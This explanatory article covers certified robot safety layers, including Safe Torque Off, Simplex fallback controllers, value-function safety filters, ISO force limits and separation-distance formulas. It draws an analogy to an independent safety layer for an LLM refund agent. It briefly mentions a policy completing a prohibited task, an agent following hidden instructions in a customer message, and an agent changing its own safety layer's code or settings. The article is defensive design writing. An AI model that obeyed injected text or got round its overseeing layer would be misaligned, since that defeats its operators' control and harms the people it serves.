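# Certified robot safety layers as a model for safe states in software agents

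## How a robot is kept safe without trusting its planner

A safety layer is a component of an automated system that can limit, replace or stop the system's actions and that works separately from the planner, the component that chooses them. In a factory robot, the planner may be a fixed program that repeats the same movements, or it may be a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into motion. Nobody can yet verify a learned policy the way an engineer verifies a relay. The established solution in industrial robotics is to base the safety argument on the layer and assume nothing about the planner. Software agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other computer systems, pose the same problem because the language model is a similar kind of planner.

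### A robot cell

For example, a robot arm might lift parts from a conveyor and pack them into boxes. Fences close three sides of its cell. The fourth is open so that a worker can collect full boxes, and a laser scanner monitors the floor there. A learned policy moves the arm. A small separate computer, the safety controller, reads the scanner and cuts the arm's motor torque when someone steps in. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes cells with this layout in its Technical Manual, which follows the 2012 American robot standard. According to the manual, in most circumstances the robot automatically reaches a safe state when a worker enters the safeguarded space.

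The policy is the most capable part of the cell, but its makers can guarantee less about it than about any other part. Current policies are often vision-language-action models, which turn images and a request in ordinary language into motor commands. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's latest model of this type can walk a humanoid to a table, pick up a watering can and place it on a low shelf. No one wrote down the rule such a network uses to select a movement, so no one can check it by reading it. Rajesh Velegalati, a security analyst at the test-equipment company Keysight, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* that the same prompt often gives him different outputs, which he thinks is unacceptable where safety is at stake. He wants a guardrail between the AI and the hardware that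 enforces rules at run time. A planner can also injure someone while carrying out its task. In the same article, David Garrett of the chip company Synaptics recalls a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger in 2022 because the child had not moved his hand before the robot made its move.

The scanner detects only whether something is inside a region that the installer has marked out. It does not distinguish a worker from a pallet, has no data on what the arm is about to do, and cannot move or stop anything. The safety controller applies a fixed rule to the signals from the scanner and the emergency-stop button. It receives no camera images or instructions, and it cannot pack a box or check whether the policy is packing the right part. Its output goes to the motor drives, where it triggers a function called Safe Torque Off. Under the standard definition, given by the drive manufacturer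 Schneider Electric, this function prevents force-producing power from reaching the motor. The policy may keep sending commands after that, but they cannot drive the motor, and the policy has no connection through which to restore power.

A robot's model can also initiate a stop itself. Parada writes that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model that directs the motor-control model, has become better at detecting people nearby and bringing the robot to a safe stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier version 1.5, warns that a similar feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The problem with relying on such a feature is that the network whose mistakes create the hazard must also detect it. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) documents one way this can fail. In its experiments, one policy began a prohibited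 task and another took over partway through. Several policies that did not complete the task from its starting position finished it when they took over in the middle. The paper's remedy is to train an explicit holding response into the policy. This improves the planner and probably means the safety layer has to intervene less often, but the response is still a learned behaviour, whereas Safe Torque Off does not depend on the task or its progress.

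Learned models can work with separate safety controllers. Google DeepMind (2025) said that engineers can connect an earlier reasoning model to low-level safety-critical controllers specific to each robot. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, states that learned policies in industry must work with certified safety mechanisms and cannot serve as unconstrained controllers, because the robot standards impose requirements on force, speed and stopping.

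A safety layer can correct a robot's movements without stopping it. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter between a learned policy and a robot arm that adjusts each action so that the arm, and whatever it is holding, stays clear of moving obstacles. The policy needs no retraining. The filter works on single actions because these policies issue movements in batches, at a lower rate than the robot's control loop requires. The paper offers a formal guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model of the surroundings that the filter builds from perception data. Control engineers have a more general proof for a simple trusted controller that takes over from a complex one, which also depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

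### Functional safety, safety functions and safe states

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and electronic protection systems. The current definitions appear in SIST's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2011), the Slovenian edition of part 4. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* gives the example of an electric motor. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats is functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to anything. In the packing cell, the scanner and the torque cut count as functional safety, but padding on the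 corners of the gripper does not.

A safety function is one specified protective action. The formal definition, in the first edition of part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), ties each function to a specific hazardous event. For example, "When something enters the floor zone, remove torque from the arm" is a safety function against the arm striking a person. It does not protect someone outside the zone from a part that flies out of the gripper. OSHA lists such projectiles as a separate hazard, along with electric shock and burst hydraulic lines. A function also works only if its trigger does. In one accident described in the OSHA manual, a worker walked into a cell during automatic operation and the back of the arm pinned him against a post. One possible cause, according to the manual, was guarding that let a person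 enter without setting off a stop.

The standard defines a safe state as the state of the equipment when safety is achieved. A stricter definition is useful for comparing machines. Under it, a safe state is a condition in which the hazard is absent and which can last even if the planner behaves incorrectly. For the packing arm, this means the torque is off and the brakes are on. The brakes are needed because removing energy does not by itself make the arm safe. OSHA warns that a loss of hydraulic pressure can drop an arm onto a worker.

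The standard adds in a note that some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. A humanoid robot, for example, falls over without motor torque. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore uses a different stop for the G1 humanoid. A light curtain or emergency-stop button sends a signal, a fail-safe computer evaluates it, and a wireless message commands the robot's own walking controller to bring the robot to a balanced standing halt. Software must keep balancing the robot while it stands still.

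A safe state also has to last as long as the person is in danger. In another of OSHA's cases, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was stopped but still in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck him. No safeguard kept it still while he was within reach.

"Fail-safe", which is easily confused with "safe state", describes a design in which an equipment failure leads to a safe condition. The scanner in the packing cell can send a steady signal while the floor is clear, so that a cut cable or a dead power supply stops the signal just as a person stepping in would. The enabling device that a programmer holds while teaching a robot follows the same principle. The robot can move only while the switch is in its middle position, and it stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or squeezes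 it harder in fright.

IEC left the fail-safe concept out of the 1998 standard because it considered the concept valuable where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, and the standard had to cover much more complicated systems. The 2010 edition allows fail-safe design if the design meets the standard's other requirements. The 1998 text gives limit switches that cut power to a motor, possibly through relays, as an example of a low-complexity system. An engineer can list the ways that system can fail and work out what happens in each case. No such list exists for a learned policy, which is a good reason to put the fail-safe design in the safety layer, separate from the policy.

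### What "certified" means

A safety layer is certified when an outside body has checked a named function against a standard. IEC writes standards but leaves certifying products to independent bodies. OSHA notes that a third party can certify the safety functions that come with a robot. The standards also set integrity levels, which are graded limits on how often a function may fail dangerously.

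For the packing cell, the certificate would cover the chain from the scanner through the safety controller to the motor drives, but not the policy or the goods in the boxes. It would not establish that the whole cell is safe, because that depends on where the cell stands and who goes near it. OSHA calls for a separate risk assessment for each of two identical robots in the same plant, since one may be next to a wall and the other next to a walkway. Someone may also change the safety settings after an inspection, and the manual suggests comparing checksums (short codes computed from those settings) to detect this quickly.

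The humanoid study shows how one uncertified link can keep a safety chain from being certified. Its stop message travels by PROFIsafe, a communication protocol for safety signals, but the program that receives the message runs on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, which has no safety rating. The paper states that this receiving end is not certified. The stop function has to work all the way from the light curtain to the legs, so certified parts earlier in the chain do not make up for the uncertified receiver.

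A certified safeguard also protects people only while it is active. OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing and maintenance. People are often inside the cell at those times, and some of the safeguards for automatic operation, such as the scanner stop, may be switched off.

### The refund agent

An online shop might let a software agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a €40 lamp arrived broken. The agent's language model reads the message and issues a tool call, a structured request to an outside program, to fetch the order from a database. The model decides that the complaint is justified and issues a second call, to the payment service, with the order number and an amount. The payment service moves the money. A third call sends the customer an email.

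In a software agent, the language model corresponds to the robot's planner, and its tool calls correspond to motor commands. The comparison is close because some robots now work through the same kind of interface. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, developers can declare a robot's low-level control interfaces to the reasoning model, which then coordinates the steps of the task.

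The refund agent might enter €400 for €40, pay the same claim twice, or follow an instruction that a dishonest customer has hidden in the message. A safety layer would sit between the agent and the payment service. Only the layer would hold the password to the service, so every refund would have to pass through it. It would compare each request with the order record, then pass it on, reduce it or block it. The layer would have the price of the lamp and the list of earlier refunds, but it could not check whether the lamp was broken, just as the safety controller in the packing cell cannot check whether the right part is in the box.

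An instruction telling the agent never to refund more than the purchase price is worth having, but it is part of the planner, so it is not a safety layer in this sense. The same is true of the robot model that stops when it detects a person.

Deciding where to put the safety layer is easier than working out which properties of the robot case make it work and whether the refund agent has them. This matters now because agents already act on live systems and the EU's AI Act calls for high-risk AI systems that a person can halt "in a safe state".

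Some of these properties come from the arm and its surroundings more than from the engineering. A person on the floor is a good enough sign of danger that the scanner does not need to understand the task, but an honest refund claim and a fraudulent one may produce exactly the same tool call. The arm's own force comes from its motors, so cutting their power removes all of it. A refund agent can do damage by email as well as through payments, for instance by promising a customer money that the shop does not owe. If the zone is large enough, the arm stops before the worker reaches it, whereas switching off the refund agent does not bring back a payment that has already gone out.

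The stationary arm can also stay as it is over a weekend without hurting anyone. But an agent that stops after cancelling an order and before returning the money leaves a customer with neither the lamp nor the €40, and somebody or something has to finish the job. In the packing cell, wiring separates the planner from the safety layer, and an inspector can trace the wires. In the shop, both may be software on the same machines, so they are separate only if the agent has no permission to change the layer's code or settings and finds no way to do it without permission.

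## The two-controller design and what its guarantee assumes

Cutting the torque is enough to protect a worker in the packing cell, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. For machines that need continuous control, engineers install a second, simpler controller that takes over before the planner can cause an accident. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha argued for in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers can prove that such a system is safe without knowing how the planner works.

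### The three parts

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller, or planner, does the task well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller, or fallback, may do the task badly or not at all, but engineers have shown that it keeps the machine safe. The decision module checks the machine at fixed intervals and sends it a command from one of the two controllers. The decision module and the fallback together form the safety layer.

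An early prototype balanced a rod upright on a moving cart. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw explains that developers could upload untested control software while the rod was balancing. If the new software let the rod tilt too far, the simple controller took over. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's group also put a version on the web, where users could submit programs with deliberate bugs.

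The planner can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used the aircraft's path and needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying.

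The proof does not involve the planner, so engineers do not have to repeat it when the planner changes. This is a large advantage for learned planners, which are often retrained. Hobbs and colleagues caution, however, that engineers still need some confidence in the planner itself, even with a safety layer.

### Why the fallback should be simple

Identical copies of a program share its design mistakes and fail together. One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program independently and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Sha examined whether this is a good use of a limited budget. His argument has three premises: complex software has more bugs, the last bugs take the most effort to find, and every project's budget is finite. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a lecture based on his slides, gives a formula that is consistent with the first two:

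R = e^(−kCt/E)

Here R is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant.

In the lecture's example, a program of complexity 1 with a budget of 1 fails once in ten years on average, so the formula gives it a 0.90 chance of running for a year without failure. Majority voting among three independent versions would raise this to 0.97 if each version received the full budget. If the three share one budget, each version's failure rate triples and the chance drops to 0.83, lower than for a single program. The project could instead spend half its budget on the full program and half on a backup with a tenth of the complexity. If either one is enough to prevent an accident, the chance of a year without an accident is 0.996.

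That last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the system always detects when the full program has failed. If it misses one failure in ten, the probability of an accident rises from 0.4% to 2.1%. The calculation also assumes that the two programs fail independently. According to Foo, Sha acknowledged that independent faults and perfect tests are hard to achieve. The formula is also an assumption, which Sha chose to match his premises. Although the exact percentages mean little, the calculation is a good reason to spend effort on a small backup and on the test that activates it.

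By contrast, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* concludes that independent channels running in parallel are significantly better than the best single version, especially where failure is expensive. The disagreement about diversity is largely over how much the quality of each version drops when several teams share a budget. It does not count against Simplex, which also has two different programs but gives them unequal jobs. The Boeing 777 combines both approaches, according to Foo. Its flight computers have three channels with three different processors in each, and its software pairs a sophisticated new controller with an older one derived from the 747.

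An earlier edition of *Simplicity to Control Complexity* illustrates the division of labour with a programming exam. A student called Joe can write bubble sort, a slow way to put a list in order, but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quick sort right. A correct, fast program earns an A, a correct, slow one earns a B, and an incorrect one fails. Foo gives Sha's solution, which is to run quick sort and pass its output to bubble sort. Bubble sort needs only one pass over a list already in order, and it repairs the order if quick sort has made a mistake. But it cannot bring back an item that quick sort has deleted. A fallback can repair only some of a planner's mistakes, so the switch has to happen before the planner makes one that the fallback cannot repair.

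### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

The region depends on both the machine and the fallback. For example, a car with better brakes can recover from closer to the wall. For simple machines whose behaviour follows linear equations, Sha's method finds the largest ellipsoid of permitted states that the machine never leaves under the fallback's control. Foo notes that engineers may have to find the region by experiment when they have no precise model, as in some chemical plants.

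In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a method that also works for some nonlinear machines. They look for a function B that is positive in every unsafe state, zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases while the fallback is in control. If a machine starts with B at or below zero, B stays there under the fallback, so the machine can never reach an unsafe state. They check the results with a separate theorem-proving program because the numerical software that searches for B can return wrong answers.

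### The switching rule and its proof

The decision module sees the machine only at intervals, so it has to consider everything that could happen before the next check. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues use, the planner keeps control if two conditions hold:

- no state that the machine could pass through before the next check is unsafe;
- every state that it could be in at the next check lies inside the recoverable region.

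If either condition fails, the fallback takes over immediately.

The proof is by induction and assumes that the machine starts inside the recoverable region. If the machine is inside the region at one check and both conditions of the check hold, it stays safe until the next check and is still inside the region then. If either condition fails, the fallback takes over inside the region, where by definition it can keep the machine safe. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the machine stays safe throughout.

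This argument holds whether the planner is competent, broken or hostile, because the second condition covers every state that could result from any command the planner might send. But if the engineers overestimate what could happen in one interval, the rule will be too cautious, and the fallback will take over when the planner would have caused no harm.

### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes can slow it at up to 4 m/s², the decision module checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the planner can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². The fallback brakes fully and then holds the cart still.

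At speed v, a cart with braking rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 2 m/s this is 4/8 = 0.5 m. It might seem that the fallback could wait until the cart is half a metre from the wall. But if the decision module lets the planner continue, the cart may accelerate for another 0.1 seconds. It would travel 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21 m in that time and reach 2.2 m/s. From that speed it needs 4.84/8 = 0.605 m to stop. The fallback must therefore take over at any check where the cart is less than 0.21 + 0.605 = 0.815 m from the wall. For checking interval T and possible acceleration a, the general formula is:

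switching distance = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/2b

If the check finds the cart 0.80 m from the wall, immediate braking would stop it with 0.30 m to spare. If the planner keeps control for one more interval, the cart could be 0.59 m from the wall and moving at 2.2 m/s, and it would then hit the wall at about 0.35 m/s even with full braking. The module therefore has to intervene at 0.80 m, while it can still stop the cart in time.

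Some of this room is needed only because the module doesn't know the planner's next command. If the module can read that command, and the command holds the speed at 2 m/s, the switching distance falls to 0.7 m. Checking only once every half second has a much larger effect, raising the distance to 2.375 m, nearly three times the original figure.

The result also depends on the brakes performing as the engineers expect. If a wet floor reduces braking to 3 m/s², a cart that the module let through at 0.815 m could hit the wall at 1.1 m/s, even though the switching rule worked as designed. Real machines also have sensor and brake delays, which this calculation leaves out, so robot installers have to allow more distance than the formula gives.

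### The general form: safety filters

A safety filter generalises the switch. It checks each command from a planner and changes any that could make a later failure unavoidable. Control engineers often define a filter by measuring how close the machine comes to failure.

Let x be the machine's state and u a command, and let f(x, u) be the state that results. The failure set F contains all the states that the designers want to rule out. A margin function ℓ(x) is negative inside F and zero or positive outside it. For the cart, ℓ can be the distance to the wall. The value function V(x) is the largest minimum margin that any sequence of commands can achieve from x:

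V(x) = max over all command sequences of [ min over all future times of ℓ ]

V(x) is how close the machine comes to failure at its worst moment if it is controlled in the best possible way from state x. The safe set S contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. For the cart, full braking is the best option, so V is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. When the cart is 0.815 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, V is 0.315 m. After the worst possible interval under the planner, V is exactly zero.

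*Safety with Agency* (2025), which applies a filter to AI-assisted motor racing, obtains V from an equation that relates each state to the next. In its basic form the equation is:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The value of a state is either the margin now or the best value available after one more step, whichever is smaller. A command can be scored in the same way:

Q(x, u) = min{ ℓ(x), V(f(x, u)) }

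*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the override rule. The filter lets the planner's command u through if Q(x, u) ≥ 0, and otherwise replaces it with the command that has the highest Q. The machine starts in the safe set and every permitted step keeps it there, so the same induction applies. The paper also defines failure over the whole history of states, so the filter can enforce rules about sequences. A rule against paying the same claim twice would be one example.

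The value function gives the largest possible safe set, so a filter based on it interrupts the planner as rarely as any safe filter can. For robots that follow a fixed motion rule, *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) proves a related result, that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest collision-free set that the robot never leaves.

Computing V exactly is practical only for fairly simple machines, because the number of states to examine tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers can instead choose one backup policy and simulate it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the filter accepts a command only if the backup policy can recover from the next state. The designer establishes this by simulating the backup policy for a limited number of steps and relying on a final set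 of states that it never leaves. For the cart, that set is "stationary and not touching the wall". This method gives a smaller safe set than V would, because a different backup policy might recover from states where this one fails.

Other filters adjust the command instead of replacing it, as the *VLPSA* filter does for a robot arm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a type based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. This type of filter outputs the permitted command closest to the planner's own. It would slow the cart gently from farther away, whereas Simplex would brake later and at full force. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes similar filters that would change a chatbot's reply before it leads the user into danger.

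### Variants that relax the requirements

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. A variant called Neural Simplex returns control to the planner when it is safe. It also retrains the planner, a neural network, after it produces a potentially unsafe command. Its developers tried it on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Like the traditional design, Neural Simplex needs a reliable fallback.

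Even when it is safe to return control to the planner, doing so can cause repeated switching. Once the fallback has slowed the cart to 1 m/s, the switching distance is only 0.29 m, so the planner may regain control, accelerate towards the wall and lose control again. Designers therefore often need a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away.

A verified fallback is difficult to obtain. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that many Simplex publications assume the fallback and the switching rule are correct. They also find that verification methods often produce a recoverable region that is too small, so the fallback takes over unnecessarily. Their system starts with a small region and extends it during operation. Whenever the planner proposes a command that would leave the region, the fallback takes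 control and the system tries to prove that the resulting state would have been recoverable. If it succeeds, the planner may enter that state next time.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement to verify the fallback in advance. In their design, the decision module always stores a complete backup plan that it has already checked. For the cart, the plan might be to brake for half a second and then stay still. At each interval the following happens:

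1. The planner proposes a command.
2. The fallback program builds a plan that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan, assuming that the machine repeats the last command forever.
4. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan.

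The system provably stays safe whatever either controller produces, provided that the first stored plan is safe and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The design was tested on groups of F-16 aircraft flown by imperfect neural networks. In one scenario with 15 aircraft crossing a circle, the networks alone caused a collision, while the full system kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

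A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove what they call transparency, which means that the planner keeps control at every step if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components work as well as possible. Tests should measure both safety and transparency. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends reporting how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides, since a robot that constantly stops is of little use.

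Black-Box Simplex bases its safety guarantee on the decision module rather than on a proof that the fallback is safe. The decision module must therefore have an accurate model of the machine and enough time to run that model. This is useful when the fallback is another neural network, but it does not help if nobody can predict what a command will do.

### What the proof needs

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. Their paper is a research agenda, and it identifies the writing of specifications and the accuracy of abstract models as open problems. Both are among the conditions on which the safety proof depends. None of the conditions mentions motors or distances, so engineers can check them for a software agent too. Apart from starting inside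 the recoverable region, the system needs the following:

1. A measurable state. The safety layer must be able to tell where the system is, with a known limit on the error. Crenshaw notes that the balancing rod could have fallen if a sensor had been faulty, because the software would have been making its decisions from wrong readings. If the cart's distance sensor may be wrong by 5 cm, the switching distance has to grow by 5 cm. The reading must also be recent enough to describe the present state.

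2. A model of what can happen in one step. It need not predict exactly what the planner will do, but it must include every result that could follow before the next check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee becomes invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model, as the cart does on a wet floor. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by including a wider range of outcomes, at the cost of more interruptions.

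3. A stated failure set. Someone has to specify which states are unacceptable in terms that the layer can check. The proof covers only those states. A cart with a perfect guarantee against hitting the wall may still run over someone's foot.

4. A fallback that works. It must keep the system safe from every state in the recoverable region, for as long as necessary. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, the first fallback is a braking manoeuvre that the designers verify in advance for every state in the robot's operating envelope. Crenshaw adds that Simplex is useless for a task that has no minimal version separate from the desired one, because there is then nothing simpler for the fallback to do.

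5. Time to act. The layer must finish its check and the fallback must take effect before the system leaves the recoverable region. Yang and colleagues require the calculation of possible states to take no longer than one checking interval. They also suggest calculating some of the results in advance when the computer is too slow.

6. A layer that every action passes through. If the planner can send even one command by another route, the next state may lie outside the region and the induction fails. The planner must also be unable to disable the layer, deliberately or by accident. Mehmood and colleagues suggest putting the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash an operating system they share with the decision module.

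## Force limits, protected space and measured stops in robots

A factory arm can meet most of these conditions because it injures people through physical contact. The injury depends on how hard the arm presses or strikes, how small the contact area is, how fast the arm is moving and how close the person is. An encoder on each motor shaft measures speed, a laser scanner measures distance, and the motor current or a joint sensor gives the force. The drives that power the motors can then cap the speed and force.

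A 100-newton push to the chest from a robot arm has the same effect whatever the planner's reason for the movement, whether it was packing a box, obeying a malicious instruction or reacting to a faulty camera. One way to protect people is power and force limiting, which lets the arm touch them but keeps the contact gentle. Another is speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the arm before it can reach them.

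### Force and pressure limits

The first detailed rules for force limiting came in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps part of the body against something and the person cannot pull away, from transient contact, in which the robot knocks a body part that is free to recoil. It sets separate limits for 29 body regions. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the limits draw on a University of Mainz study of 100 people that looked for the force or pressure at which pain begins.

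The table gives some of the force limits in newtons (N). A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object.

| Body region | Clamping | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Face | 65 N | not permitted |

Pain usually starts well before injury, so the limits leave a safety margin. However, the evidence for them is uneven. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, notes that some values came from volunteer studies and others from unverified literature.

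The danger of contact depends on pressure as well as force. An arm pressing with 20 N through a flat pad of 4 cm² exerts a pressure of 5 N/cm². The same force through a blade that touches the skin over 0.01 cm² produces 2,000 N/cm², far above any limit in the specification. Control Design reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots made this point at a 2016 conference by asking whether a force-limited robot is acceptable when it is handling a knife. An installer therefore has to assess the tool and the workpiece along with the arm.

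For impacts, installers can turn a force limit into a speed limit. The specification models the body part as a mass m_H on a spring of stiffness k, which the moving arm, with effective mass m_R, compresses. If all the energy of the collision goes into the spring, the highest permissible speed is:

v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 15 kg. The specification's model gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, so the reduced mass μ is 10.9 kg and the arm may hit the chest at up to 0.54 m/s. A hand is stiffer, at 75 N/mm, but its mass is only 0.6 kg, so it recoils easily and the limit rises to 1.35 m/s. An arm moving at 1 m/s would be slow enough for a free hand but too fast for a chest. The pressure limits may require an even lower speed.

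ISO has since moved these rules into its main robot standard, ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions clause by clause. The 2011 edition listed force limiting as an option and gave no details. Part 2 of the 2025 edition, which covers complete installations, contains requirements for it and obliges installers to measure contact forces and pressures. The values for the 29 body regions are unchanged and appear in an annex that is formally only informative, although the binding text refers to it. The formula for the separation distance is in a binding annex.

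The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the safety of an arm depends on what it is holding and where it works. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, introduces a class of small robots with less demanding reliability targets. Robots in this class have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. These limits are the same whether the robot runs a fixed program or a learned policy.

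Hartmann and colleagues expect the measurements to make installations slower and more expensive, even for simple applications. But the resulting limits apply to every task the arm might do, because people's bodies stay the same when the task changes. The refund agent's limits have no such fixed basis, since a limit of €100 per refund, for example, is a business decision.

### Stop categories and drive functions

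If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety layer has to stop it. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- In a category 0 stop, the machine cuts power to its motors immediately. Friction and mechanical brakes bring it to rest.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine, and the power goes off once it is stationary.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors brake the machine and the power stays on.

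Category 0 needs the fewest working parts, so it suits cases where the drive may be faulty. But a heavy arm may leave its path, since each joint slows down separately. A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path, but only if the drive works during braking. In case the drive fails, the safety controller can cut the power after a fixed time, whether or not the arm has finished braking. Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as a worker reaching in for a box, because the arm can resume quickly. Under the standard, category 2 cannot be used for an emergency stop.

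Modern drives have these stops built in as safety functions. Safe Torque Off, the function in the packing cell, produces a category 0 stop and provides the last step of a category 1 stop. For a category 2 stop, the drive holds the arm in position, monitors it, and removes the torque if the arm moves.

Another drive function, Safely-Limited Speed, lets a motor run but keeps it below a set speed. The drive compares the measured speed with the limit and starts a stop if the motor exceeds it. The policy may choose any speed below the limit, so the limit forms a simple envelope. Installers limit the robot to 250 mm/s when someone has to guide it with hand controls from inside the cell. At that speed the person has more time to get out of the way, and the arm needs less distance to stop.

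The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. These limits matter because a laser scanner protects people only if the arm stops as quickly as the installer assumed, and a heavier load or a worn brake lengthens the stop.

### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring uses the stopping figures to work out how far away a person must be. The required distance S is the sum of six terms:

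S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance that the person covers while the arm reacts and stops.
- S_r is the distance that the arm covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance that the arm covers while braking.
- C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the possible error in the arm's position.

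The reasoning is the same as for the cart and the wall, except that the person, unlike the wall, is also moving. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The last three terms add up to 0.2 m. The person walks for the full 0.4 seconds, so S_h is 0.64 m. The arm travels 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking.

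S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

Most of the required distance comes from the person's movement, so the arm's stopping time adds more than the 0.15 m the arm travels while braking. If better brakes halved the stopping time, the required distance would fall by 0.315 m, including 0.24 m because the person would have less time to walk. Slowing the arm has a similar effect. At 0.25 m/s with the same braking rate, the required distance is only 0.51 m.

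The safety layer can also run the calculation in reverse and find the highest speed that is safe at the present distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula. With d for the distance, v_h for the person's speed, a for the braking rate, T for the reaction time and A for all the allowances together, it is:

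v = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − A)) − aT − v_h

For the arm in the example, this gives a permitted speed of 1 m/s at 1.09 m, as expected. The permitted speed drops to 0.65 m/s at 0.80 m and 0.23 m/s at 0.50 m. At 0.36 m the arm must already be stationary, because the person could cover 0.16 m before the arm reacts and the remaining 0.20 m is the allowance for errors.

These figures depend on how fast the person moves. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 m in the same 0.4 seconds, and the arm would need 1.65 m of separation. If the installer had planned for a walking pace, the runner could reach the arm while it was still moving.

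The usual method also loses a lot of production time, since it assumes that anyone nearby is heading for the robot. When Parma and colleagues tested it in a 15,000-second simulation with recorded human movements, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps of its task. They then used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the arm and the person would get during a worst-case stop. A controller that made this prediction and could steer around the person completed 994 laps, but it strayed from the planned path, which could make the arm hit other equipment. A second version reduced the mean deviation from the path by 63%. If this version cannot find a safe command, it brakes as hard as the motors allow.

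This improvement assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes, an assumption the basic method does not need. Two measures make it more reasonable: the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, and a minimum distance of 0.25 m is meant to absorb the remaining error.

### Collision filters beneath learned policies

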